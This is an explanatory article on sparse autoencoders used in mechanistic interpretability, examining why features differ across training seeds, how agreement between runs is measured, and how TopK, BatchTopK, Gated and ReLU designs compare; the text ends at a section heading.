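# Sparse autoencoder designs meant to make features more stable

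## What a sparse autoencoder learns and how agreement between runs is measured

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. When a language model reads text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token (a word or piece of a word). Single entries in the vector are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated concepts, a problem called polysemanticity. An SAE rewrites the vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope each direction stands for one thing a person can name, such as percent signs or adverbs of frequency. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer trained networks, and researchers apply them to image models as well as language models.

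Two SAEs trained on the same activations often learn different directions. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two runs on the language model Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. The runs differed only in the seed, the number that fixes a training run's random choices. Researchers have proposed several SAE designs to make features more stable, and have credited some older designs with the same effect. Whether any of them works depends a good deal on what counts as the same feature and on how much the two runs had in common before training.

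### The network and its loss

Take an activation vector $x$ and an SAE with $m$ features, where $m$ is usually several times the length of $x$. The encoder turns $x$ into $m$ numbers, and the decoder turns those numbers back into an approximation of $x$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec} = b_{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Each row of $W_{enc}$ sets how strongly one feature responds to the input. The activation rule $\sigma$ then sets most of the $m$ numbers to zero and leaves none negative. The resulting activation value $f_i(x)$ scales the decoder direction $d_i$, which is column $i$ of $W_{dec}$. A feature is the unit $i$, with its activation value and decoder direction. (Many papers use "latent" for the unit, and the older literature on dictionary learning uses "atom" for the direction.) The full set of decoder directions is the dictionary,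 and $m$ is the dictionary size. For example, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, used activation vectors of 512 numbers from a small language model, Pythia-70m, and gave their SAEs 8,192 features, of which 64 could be active at once in the sparsest setting.

Training adjusts the weights and biases to make a loss small. Its general form, as Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) write it in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, is

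$$L(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x)) + \alpha\,L_{aux}$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises too much feature activation on an input. In the standard recipe, $\sigma$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and $S$ is the L1 norm, here the sum of the activation values. The TopK rule keeps the $k$ largest values and zeroes the others, so it needs no penalty. Some recipes add the last term, often to revive features that have stopped firing. Two figures describe the finished SAE: L0, the average number of features active on one input, and explained variance, the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures.

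The loss has no term for agreement with another run or for whether a direction corresponds to anything the larger network uses.

### Why researchers want the same features every time

Much work with SAEs assumes that a second run would return the same features. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it, then suppress it to change the model's behaviour or cite it as a step in an explanation of how the model works. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that seed dependence undermines this work, because each new run has to be labelled from scratch and other groups struggle to replicate the explanation. They add that when a lab trains an SAE on private data and publishes only the dictionary with its labels, outsiders cannot check the labels against the data, and recurrence across runs is some of the little evidence they have.

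Agreement between runs is also part of a more ambitious goal, which is to find a canonical set of features. Leask and colleagues call a set canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no feature splits into simpler ones. Uniqueness requires agreement between runs, but agreement doesn't show that the features are complete or atomic. Paulo and Belrose take their own result as a reason to give up on the goal and treat an SAE as one useful way of decomposing activation space. Song and colleagues reply that a useful decomposition is more useful if its parts recur. That seems right, though how much it matters depends on the application. A safety argument that rests on one named feature needs that feature to recur, while exploratory work can tolerate a good deal of seed dependence.

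Some researchers now check agreement between runs before they build on an SAE's features. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) retrained an SAE five times before relying on its taxonomy of reasoning steps, and on average 93.3% of the features had a match between runs. The paper gives the dictionary's small size, only 15 features, as a reason for the high figure. A review of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), recommends that every SAE evaluation report agreement across seeds next to reconstruction loss.

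### Why the answer need not be unique

Some differences between runs are harmless because they don't affect the SAE's output. Features have no natural order, so shuffling the encoder rows, their biases and the decoder columns in the same way changes nothing. With ReLU, multiplying a feature's encoder row and bias by any positive number and dividing its decoder column by the same number also leaves the output unchanged. SAEs are usually trained with every decoder column held at length one, which removes this freedom of scale, and comparing features by angle ignores length anyway.

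The other causes do produce different dictionaries. The loss is not convex, so training can settle in many different local optima depending on where it starts, and Paulo and Belrose attribute the seed dependence they measured to this. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of how training can get stuck. Suppose the data contain two inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the SAE has two features, at most one of which may fire at a time. The best solution gives each input its own feature and has zero error. Now suppose feature 1 fires on both inputs with value 1 and adds (½, ½), while feature 2 never fires. The squared error is ½ on each input, or 1 in total. Moving feature 1's output towards one input raises the error on the other by at least as much as it lowers the error on the first, and making feature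 1 fire more or less strongly does not help either. As long as feature 1 fires on both inputs, no change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone lowers the error.

Tang and colleagues also show that, under a simplified loss for very sparse data, an SAE with more features than the data contain has many zero-error solutions, some of which recover none of the true directions.

Agreement between runs also depends on how well the dictionary size fits the data. Song and colleagues built artificial data from known directions, so they could compare each dictionary with the truth as well as with other runs. With 160 features for 80 true directions, the average cosine similarity after pairing was 0.95 with the truth but 0.77 between runs. They attribute the gap to spare capacity, which lets several learned directions represent one true direction about equally well, so different runs settle on different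 ones. Some of the gap, however, comes from how the averages are calculated. The comparison with the truth uses the best 80 pairs and drops the 80 leftover features, whereas the comparison between runs includes all 160. With too little capacity, 80 features for 800 true directions, similarity fell to 0.75 with the truth and 0.60 between runs. A dictionary that small cannot represent every true direction, and the runs differed in which ones they learned.

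Sparsity can favour features that combine simpler ones. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger SAE has room for nine, one for each combination, and needs only one to describe the same square. The second description is sparser, so a sparsity penalty favours it, even though "blue" and "square" are the simpler units.

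Finally, two runs may find the same subspace of activation space but represent it with different directions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that features that almost never reappeared across runs still spanned much the same lower-dimensional subspaces. On this account, a feature missing from one run often reflects a different choice of basis, and that run's dictionary still contains the information the feature carried.

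### What differs between two runs

Studies differ in what they change between two runs. The seed usually controls the starting weights, and it may also control batch order, the sequence in which training examples arrive. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) compares the protocols of three papers. Paulo and Belrose varied the starting weights and kept batch order fixed, as did Song and colleagues. The paper that introduced archetypal SAEs, which build their decoder directions out of data points, varied batch order and gave every archetypal run the same starting dictionary. Numbers from the two protocols are not comparable. Lim and colleagues, who also used the first protocol, note that a shared data order probably makes runs easier to match, so even that protocol is somewhat lenient.

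Researchers may compare SAEs without realising that they started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a large public collection, used the same seed. They suspect that this is why an earlier study succeeded in matching features between neighbouring layers.

The content and amount of training data also affect which features an SAE learns. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) compared SAEs trained on text generated by the model itself with SAEs trained on a set of instructions. On Pythia 2.8B, the shared fraction between seeds was 0.29 with the generated text and 0.22 with the instructions, but on Pythia 1.4B both were about 0.71. The amount of data has a larger effect. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference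 trained on 500 million. For one design on the language model Gemma-2-2B, the share of features with a close counterpart in the reference rose from 2% to 17% to 29%, while reconstruction was already near the reference level. These runs may not have been independent. In two of the three matched pairs that the paper prints, which come from a different design, the feature has the same index number in both dictionaries. Independent starting weights would almost never produce that, so scarce data could reduce agreement more than these figures suggest.

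The effect of dictionary size can be studied by comparing runs of different sizes, where feature splitting (a general feature breaking into specific ones) is expected, or by measuring how well runs of equal size agree as that size grows. For runs of equal size, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports matches between seeds for 91.8% of features at size 512, 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768. The largest SAEs also had twice as many active features per input, so size may not account for the whole drop. Paulo and Belrose varied dictionary size and the number of active features separately and found that raising either one lowers agreement.

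### Measures of agreement

Nearly every measure starts from the cosine similarity of two decoder directions, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For two dictionaries A and B of size $m$, matched cosine is the average similarity under the best one-to-one pairing:

$$\text{matched cosine}(A,B) = \frac{1}{m}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos\big(a_i,\,b_{\pi(i)}\big)$$

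Here $\pi$ ranges over all ways of matching each feature of A to its own partner in B. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the best matching without trying them all. Song and colleagues use a version with absolute values, the Pairwise Dictionary Mean Correlation Coefficient (PW-MCC), which also gives the maximum score to two exactly opposite directions. Because activation values are never negative, such a pair adds opposite vectors to the reconstruction, so the plain version is stricter. Brzozowski and Chung report a distance, equal to one minus the plain version.

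Mean maximum cosine pairs each feature of A with its nearest neighbour in B and averages the cosines. The pairing need not be one-to-one, so several features of A can share a neighbour. The shared fraction is the proportion of A's features whose cosine with their counterpart is above a threshold, usually 0.7. A small table of cosines shows how the choice of pairing changes the result.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
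|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs A1 and A2 with B1, and A3 with B3. The mean is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.87, and all three features score above 0.7, so the shared fraction is 3/3. One-to-one matching can use B1 only once. The best total comes from A1–B1, A2–B2 and A3–B3, with a mean of (0.95 + 0.40 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.70 and a shared fraction of 2/3. The nearest-neighbour score also depends on direction. Starting from B, the best values are 0.95, 0.40 and 0.75, with a mean of 0.70.

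The gap is much smaller for real dictionaries of equal size. Paulo and Belrose found that the Hungarian algorithm pairs most features with their nearest neighbours, and when Gerasimov and colleagues swapped one matching rule for the other, the two sets of matched features overlapped by 98%.

A bigger difficulty is that "shared" has more than one definition. Paulo and Belrose compute one pairing from the decoder directions and another from the encoder rows, and call a feature shared only if both pairings choose the same partner and both cosines exceed 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports this strict count and a looser one that requires only a decoder neighbour with a cosine above 0.7. The two pairings can agree on a partner long before both cosines exceed 0.7. In the 5-million-token runs of Ghosh and colleagues, they chose the same partner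 for 67% of features, but only 2% also passed the threshold.

The 0.7 threshold comes from Leask and colleagues, who moved features from a larger SAE into a smaller one trained on GPT-2. Features whose cosine with every existing feature was below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction, while closer ones tended to make it worse. The same researchers chose 0.4 for the Gemma Scope SAEs, so 0.7 is a convention, but it is far above chance. When Lim and colleagues randomly rotated one dictionary, which preserves the angles between its features but destroys any real correspondence with the other dictionary, no pair reached 0.7. Average nearest-match cosines are above zero even by chance, because in 512 dimensions the nearest of 8,192 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.17.

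The reappearance rate describes a single feature across many runs. Gerasimov and colleagues train $N+1$ SAEs, pick one as the anchor, and count how many of the others contain a close match to its feature $i$:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big[\max_j \cos\big(d_i^{(0)},\,d_j^{(k)}\big)\ge 0.7\Big]$$

They call a feature stable if the rate is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%. With their 95 comparison runs, a stable feature has a match in at least 91 and an unstable one in at most 4. Lim and colleagues also call a feature stable if it reappears in both of two other runs, but this is a much easier test, which a feature with a true rate of 70% would pass about half the time.

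All these measures compare weights, which may not be enough. Song and colleagues had a language model rate, out of 10, how similar the written explanations of paired features were. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3 and pairs just below that averaged 4.1, though each average covers only 20 pairs. On Pythia-70m, Lim and colleagues found that features that matched across runs also fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90.

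In image models, closely matched features can still have different effects. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) removed a feature from the image encoder DINOv2, separately removed the matching feature found by another seed's SAE, and compared the two changes in the encoder's output. At layer 6, 208 of the 512 pairs whose decoder and encoder cosines both exceeded 0.7 failed to produce nearly the same change. The SAEs there were unusually dense, with 552 features active per token. At layer 11, with a smaller and much sparser dictionary, 226 of 2,016 such pairs failed. A high cosine therefore makes a shared function likely, but how likely depends on the SAE.

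Cosines can also be misleading when the activations share a large offset. Directions from the origin to points near the data then all point partly along that offset, so unrelated directions look similar. Brzozowski and Chung grouped activations from Pythia-160m into clusters and found that the cluster centres had an average cosine of 0.36 with one another. After they subtracted the mean activation, the average was 0.002.

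### Stability and convergence between runs

Stability, as measured so far, is agreement between the final dictionaries of two runs, whatever its cause. Convergence between runs is a stronger property, because it requires the dictionaries to start apart and move together during training. Brzozowski and Chung distinguish the two and call convergence "stabilization".

If two runs start with the same decoder directions, the distance between their dictionaries is zero before training, and close agreement at the end may only mean that training moved them little or moved them alike. The agreement therefore gives no evidence that the data would lead different starting points to the same features. Brzozowski and Chung raise this objection to archetypal SAEs. They propose measuring the distance between dictionaries from the first training step onwards, using runs whose decoders start with different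 directions.

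## TopK autoencoders and the argument for a unique dictionary

Song and colleagues argue that two TopK SAEs that start from different weights should learn the same dictionary if they reconstruct the data perfectly and the data are varied enough. They base this on a uniqueness theorem from earlier work on dictionary learning. They also trained SAEs on artificial data and on Pythia-160M, where pairs of TopK runs reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80. The experiments are better evidence than the theorem, because real training does not come close to meeting the theorem's conditions.

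### How TopK and BatchTopK choose features

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, adapted TopK to language models from a 2013 design by Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey. The encoder keeps the $k$ largest of its raw outputs, called pre-activations:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec})\big)$$

Researchers can therefore set L0 directly instead of tuning a penalty to reach the value they want. TopK also avoids a side effect of the L1 penalty, which pushes every active value toward zero, even for features that belong in the reconstruction.

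Large SAEs tend to accumulate dead features, which no longer fire and so no longer learn. They matter for stability because a dead feature's direction is mostly an accident of the training run. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of features die. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each feature at first responds to its own decoder direction, and added an auxiliary loss that trains dead features to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. With both changes, only 7% of the features in a 16-million-feature SAE were dead. Song and colleagues left out the auxiliary loss.

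TopK gives every input the same number of features, however complicated the input is. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxes this by applying the limit to a whole batch. BatchTopK pools the pre-activations of all $B$ inputs in the batch and keeps the $B \times k$ largest. For example, if $k = 2$ and two inputs have pre-activations (9, 7, 6, 1) and (3, 2, 1, 0), TopK keeps 9 and 7 for the first and 3 and 2 for the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest of the eight, so the first input gets three features (9, 7, 6) and the second gets one (3).

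After training, an input's features should not depend on what else is in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore record the smallest surviving value in each of many batches and use the average as a fixed threshold $\theta$. In the notation of *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), where $\tilde f_{ij}$ is the pre-activation of feature $j$ on input $i$, the rule becomes

$$f_{ij} = \tilde f_{ij}\,\mathbf{1}[\tilde f_{ij} > \theta]$$

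At the same average L0, BatchTopK reconstructed activations from GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B better than TopK did.

### The uniqueness theorem

Let $D$ be the matrix whose columns are the $m$ decoder directions, and call a list of activation values $f$ a $k$-sparse code if at most $k$ of its entries are non-zero. Leaving the bias aside, an SAE with perfect reconstruction writes every activation vector as $x = Df$. The spark condition requires that no activation vector have two such descriptions:

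$$Df = Df' \;\Rightarrow\; f = f' \qquad \text{for all } k\text{-sparse } f, f'$$

Equivalently, every set of $2k$ or fewer directions is linearly independent. For example, the condition fails if $k = 2$ and $d_1 + d_2 = d_3 + d_4$, because the two pairs produce the same vector and are equally sparse.

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that this condition, with enough data, also makes the dictionary unique. There is a set of

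$$N = k\binom{m}{k}^2$$

There is a set of $N$ $k$-sparse codes that determines any dictionary $D$ satisfying the spark condition, up to the order and scale of its columns. If a second dictionary of the same size reproduces all $N$ vectors that $D$ generates from these codes, using $k$-sparse codes of its own, then it is $D$ with its columns reordered and rescaled. Song and colleagues impose the spark condition on both dictionaries, but the original result requires it only for $D$.

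When $k = 1$, every activation vector is a multiple of a single dictionary direction, so the second dictionary must contain a direction parallel to each direction in the first. By the spark condition, no two directions in the first are parallel, so each needs its own counterpart, and these counterparts account for all $m$ directions in the second dictionary. For larger $k$, vectors built from the same $k$ features fill a $k$-dimensional subspace. Given enough of these vectors, at least $k$ must also share a set of features in the second dictionary, which therefore has $k$ directions spanning the same subspace. The proof then uses the intersections of such subspaces to recover the individual directions.

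Song and colleagues apply the theorem to TopK on three premises. TopK produces $k$-sparse codes by construction, training drives the reconstruction error towards zero, and the data cover enough combinations of features. To obtain the spark condition, they introduce what they call the round-trip property. If $E$ is the encoder, then decoding any $k$-sparse code and encoding the result must return the original code:

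$$E(Df) = f$$

The spark condition follows from the round-trip property. If $Df = Df'$, the encoder receives the same vector both times and returns the same code, so $f = f'$. The round-trip property itself follows from zero reconstruction error and "reachability", which means that every $k$-sparse code is the encoder's output for some training input.

### How far real training meets the conditions

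The spark condition is probably the easiest part of the argument to satisfy. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, show that almost every matrix satisfies it if the activation vectors have at least $2k$ entries. Pythia-160M's activation vectors have 768 entries, and $2k$ was only 40 in the TopK runs that agreed best. But trained dictionaries are not random matrices, and *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says it is poorly understood whether they satisfy the condition. Checking is impractical because it is NP-hard, as *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes when it applies the same condition to ordered dictionaries. If TopK dictionaries usually satisfy the condition, though, dictionaries from ReLU SAEs of similar sparsity should too, so it gives no reason to prefer TopK.

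*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that one linear map followed by ReLU cannot recover every sparse code when there are more features than entries in the activation vector. The argument carries over to TopK with $k \ge 2$, so the round-trip property fails there too. Suppose the encoder did recover every code, and let $P = W_{enc}D$. Column $i$ of $P$ lists the pre-activations when feature $i$ alone is active with value 1, so it must have 1 in position $i$ and nothing positive elsewhere. Now let features $i$ and $j$ both be active with value 1. The pre-activations are the sum of columns $i$ and $j$, and position $i$ must still equal 1, so column $j$ has 0 there. The same holds for every pair, so $P$ is the identity matrix and has rank $m$, the number of features. But the rank of $P$ cannot exceed the length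 of the activation vector, which is smaller than $m$.

Reachability fails because there are infinitely many $k$-sparse codes but only finitely many training inputs. Song and colleagues concede that nobody can verify exact reachability on finite data, and they suggest using diverse data to approximate it.

A dictionary can satisfy the spark condition without having the round-trip property. O'Neill and colleagues accept that a one-pass encoder may recover most codes from a well-behaved distribution. In practice, the encoder often fails to find the best sparse code its dictionary allows. This shortfall is called the amortisation gap, and *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) attributes it to the restricted form of the standard encoder. The theorem does not cover what happens to the dictionary when training fits it to imperfect codes.

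TopK guarantees $k$-sparsity only for the SAE's output, but the theorem also requires each activation vector itself to be a sum of at most $k$ directions. When Bussmann and colleagues let the number of active features vary across inputs, their BatchTopK SAE used a single feature on some inputs and more than 80 on others. Because these counts come from an SAE, they are indirect evidence about the activations, but they suggest that no small $k$ suits every input.

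Setting $k$ too low does more harm than setting it too high. In an artificial model with a true L0 of 11, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that an SAE with L0 of 11 learned the true features exactly. With L0 of 5, every feature was affected, and the SAE mixed features that tend to fire together. With L0 of 18, many features were still correct. Song and colleagues found the same asymmetry with 40 true directions, 8 of them active at a time. Recovery peaked at $k = 8$, fell steeply below it and declined gently above it, so they advise erring on the high side by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5. However, their activation vectors had only 8 entries, so any nine directions were linearly dependent and the spark condition could not hold. The theorem therefore can't explain why recovery was best at the right $k$.

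SAEs are further from meeting the theorem's requirement of zero reconstruction error. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to their results on GPT-4 activations levels off at a nonzero error as the dictionary grows. For $k = 32$, this error is about 20% of the variance. O'Neill and colleagues left about 6% unexplained with a ReLU SAE on GPT-2 Small. Garfinkle and Hillar extend the theorem to imperfect reconstruction. If no input has an error above a small enough $\varepsilon$, each recovered direction is off by at most a constant times $\varepsilon$. But the permitted $\varepsilon$ shrinks when two directions are nearly parallel, and errors of 6% to 20% are probably too large.

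Song and colleagues trained on too little data for the theorem's guarantee to apply. They used $5 \times 10^8$ tokens, whereas the theorem's formula gives about $10^{133}$ activation vectors for 16,384 features and $k = 20$. Hillar and Sommer also prove a version for randomly drawn codes, which needs $(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$ vectors, or about $10^{67}$. Both theoretical amounts are sufficient but not necessary, and Hillar and Sommer cite experiments in which less data was enough.

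Even with unlimited data, the existence of a unique best dictionary would not ensure that training finds it. Hillar and Sommer leave that question open, and the example from Tang and colleagues, in which one feature fires on both inputs, shows how an SAE can get stuck. Newer theorems about SAEs themselves also have demanding conditions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery in the limit where almost every input has just one active feature. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) removes the need to know the number of true features, but still assumes a maximum number per input.

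### Experiments on artificial data

Song and colleagues first tested the argument where its conditions nearly hold. They drew 16 random directions in 8 dimensions and made 50,000 vectors, each a sum of three directions with Gaussian weights. They trained SAEs with 16 features on these vectors, giving the TopK version the correct $k$ of 3. Almost any 16 directions satisfy the spark condition at that sparsity. The data are also plentiful, since each of the 560 possible sets of three directions occurs about 90 times. TopK recovered the true directions with an average absolute cosine of 0.97, against 0.63 for the standard SAE with an L1 penalty. Across five seeds, the final score for agreement between runs was close to the recovery score for both designs.

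The set-up may explain part of the gap between the designs. Half the weights in these data are negative, and a ReLU feature cannot take a negative value. The TopK encoder in the paper's proof keeps the sign, so if the experiment used that encoder, TopK could represent values that the standard SAE could not. Chance also accounts for much of the 0.63. In 8 dimensions, the nearest of 16 random directions to a given direction typically has an absolute cosine of about 0.68 with it, and one-to-one pairing lowers that somewhat. The standard SAE may therefore have learned very little of the true dictionary. On artificial data of the same size, O'Neill and colleagues improved dictionary recovery by about 10% over a ReLU SAE by using a more powerful encoder, so the encoder matters as well as the sparsity rule.

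In the oversized dictionaries, recovery was 0.95 but agreement was only 0.77. Song and colleagues call this problem "selection ambiguity" and illustrate it with 160 features for 40 true directions. Features ranked far below the fortieth best match still had high cosine similarity to the true directions. Because there were so many good copies, the best pairing between two runs often used different features from the best pairing with the true directions. The overlap between these two selections grew during training but remained incomplete.

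This fits the theory better than the TopK argument does. Garfinkle and Hillar's guarantee covers oversized dictionaries, but for $k \ge 2$ it guarantees recovery of at least one fewer true direction for each surplus feature, so a dictionary twice the true size is not guaranteed to recover any.

The undersized dictionaries, with 80 features for 800 true directions, had lower recovery (0.75) and agreement (0.60). Another set of runs with the same sizes, in 20 dimensions, gave 0.74 and 0.62. The nearest of 800 random directions in 20 dimensions has an absolute cosine of about 0.67, so recovery was not much better than chance. When the researchers divided the 800 directions into 100 clusters and built each vector from a single cluster, agreement rose from 0.62 to 0.67, but recovery did not change.

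Real concepts also differ in how often they occur. Word frequencies, for example, roughly follow Zipf's law, so a few words are very common and most are rare. To imitate this, Song and colleagues made ten clusters of 80 directions, with the probability $p_i$ of each cluster falling with its rank. They then trained SAEs with 80 features. The number of features that went to cluster $i$ was roughly proportional to $p_i^{\beta}$, with $\beta$ between 1.26 and 1.46 depending on the skew. At $\beta = 1.34$, a cluster twice as common as another gets about two and a half times as many features. Recovery was best for the common clusters and, under the strongest skew, poor for nearly all the others.

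A single dictionary can therefore have spare features for common concepts and too few for rare ones. In a larger simulation with 400,000 true directions, frequently firing features agreed better between runs, and this relationship strengthened as the dictionary grew from 80 to 10,000 features.

### Agreement between TopK runs on Pythia-160M

Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 features on layer 8 activations from Pythia-160M, using 500 million tokens and three seeds per configuration. PW-MCC rose steadily during training and reached 0.82 for the best TopK configuration. Because the runs started from different weights, this rise is evidence of convergence in Brzozowski and Chung's sense, whereas a high final score alone would not be.

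Agreement again depended on frequency. The researchers grouped matched pairs by how often both features fired, taking the lower of the two rates.

| Activations per million tokens | Features | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

The two extreme groups together hold only 160 features, so the middle rows determine the overall score. Some of the trend may come from the grouping rule, because a bad match often pairs a common feature with a rare one, and using the lower rate counts such a pair as rare.

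Matched directions also tended to have similar explanations. GPT-4.1 wrote each explanation from the ten passages that activated the feature most strongly, and it also rated how similar the two explanations in each pair were. Pairs with cosines above 0.58, which made up 83% of all pairs, averaged 8.3 out of 10, while pairs with cosines of about 0.1 averaged 1.7. In one pair with a high cosine, both features responded to the word "births" in Wikipedia category tags. In a pair with a very low cosine, GPT-4.1 linked one feature to mathematical markup and the other to the start of code blocks in Go and Rust.

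There were exceptions, such as two features for the word "yellow" that scored 9 out of 10 even though their cosine similarity was between 0.34 and 0.58, below the usual matching threshold of 0.7. So a pair below the threshold can still share a concept, at least judging by short written explanations.

### The ranking of seven designs

Song and colleagues ran the same comparison for six other designs, and repeated it on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 65,536 features and two seeds. Among these designs, Gated SAEs compute whether a feature fires separately from how strongly it fires, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature. P-Anneal gradually changes the L1 penalty into one closer to a count of active features. Matryoshka BatchTopK trains nested dictionaries of increasing size.

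| Design | PW-MCC, Pythia-160M | PW-MCC, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| P-Anneal | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Standard (L1) | 0.47 | 0.57 |

TopK scores highest on both models, and the rest of the ranking is mostly the same, except that JumpReLU is near the bottom on one and tied for second on the other. Matryoshka BatchTopK scores about 0.15 below plain BatchTopK on both models, so nesting the dictionaries seems to reduce agreement. Song and colleagues conclude that designs with a direct constraint on L0 consistently beat those with an L1 penalty. Their results don't fully support this, because Gated SAEs, which use an L1-type penalty, score well above JumpReLU and Matryoshka BatchTopK on Pythia-160M.

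Dead features explain part of the ranking. On Pythia-160M, the standard and JumpReLU SAEs had many more dead features than the TopK and Gated SAEs. Dead features lower an average taken over the whole dictionary because they are counted in it but add almost nothing to the total. The paper doesn't report a score for live features alone, so it's unclear whether the live features in standard and JumpReLU SAEs are also less stable.

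The choice of settings is a bigger problem. For each design, the researchers tried six values of its sparsity setting ($k$, target L0 or penalty) and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC. The table therefore compares each design at its most stable setting, regardless of sparsity. On Pythia-160M, the selected $k$ for TopK was 20, the smallest they tried, and the selected penalties for the standard and P-Anneal SAEs were the largest they tried. All three might therefore have scored higher with sparser settings.

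Song and colleagues also do not report reconstruction error for the winning configurations, though they warn that high agreement with poor reconstruction can mean $k$ is too low and every run is learning the same incomplete set of features. Without those errors, readers cannot tell how much reconstruction accuracy TopK gave up to reach 0.82, or whether it would still lead if every design had to reconstruct equally well. Paulo and Belrose, by contrast, found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK ones.

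## ReLU and Gated autoencoders against TopK: two studies that disagree

In Paulo and Belrose's runs on GPT-2, ReLU and Gated SAEs, both trained with an L1 penalty, shared more features between seeds than TopK SAEs did. Song and colleagues ranked the designs in the opposite order. In both studies, each run had different starting weights and the same data order, so a shared starting point can't explain the disagreement.

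### Shrinkage and the Gated design

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty as a baseline. The SAE's decoder directions are all kept at length one. Otherwise, training could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction.

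The side effect of the penalty that TopK avoids, lower values for the features that stay active, is called shrinkage. Suppose an activation vector is exactly $a$ times one decoder direction, and only that feature fires, with value $f$. The loss is $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at

$$f = \max(a - \lambda/2,\; 0)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a feature whose true value is 0.4 doesn't fire, which is the purpose of the penalty. A feature whose true value is 3 fires at 2.5, which makes the reconstruction worse.

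Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, removed shrinkage by splitting the encoder into a gate, which decides whether a feature fires, and a magnitude part, which sets its value. In the form given by *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), the encoder is

$$\pi(x) = W_{gate}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{gate}$$

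$$f(x) = \mathbf{1}[\pi(x) > 0] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{mag}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{mag}\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The loss has three terms:

$$L(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x}(f(x)) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathrm{ReLU}(\pi(x)) \rVert_1 + \lVert x - \hat{x}_{frozen}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi(x))) \rVert_2^2$$

The penalty now applies only to the gate values. In the example above, the gate value still shrinks to 2.5, but any positive gate value lets the feature fire, and the magnitude part can output 3. The gate is an on-off step, which is flat on both sides, so the first term gives the gate weights no gradient. If only the penalty trained them, it would push every gate shut. The last term prevents this by training the gate values to reconstruct the input on their own. It uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that the shrunken values don't influence the decoder directions.

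Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that, on language models of up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs needed about half as many active features as SAEs trained with the usual L1 method to reconstruct activations comparably well.

### How many features the TopK runs shared

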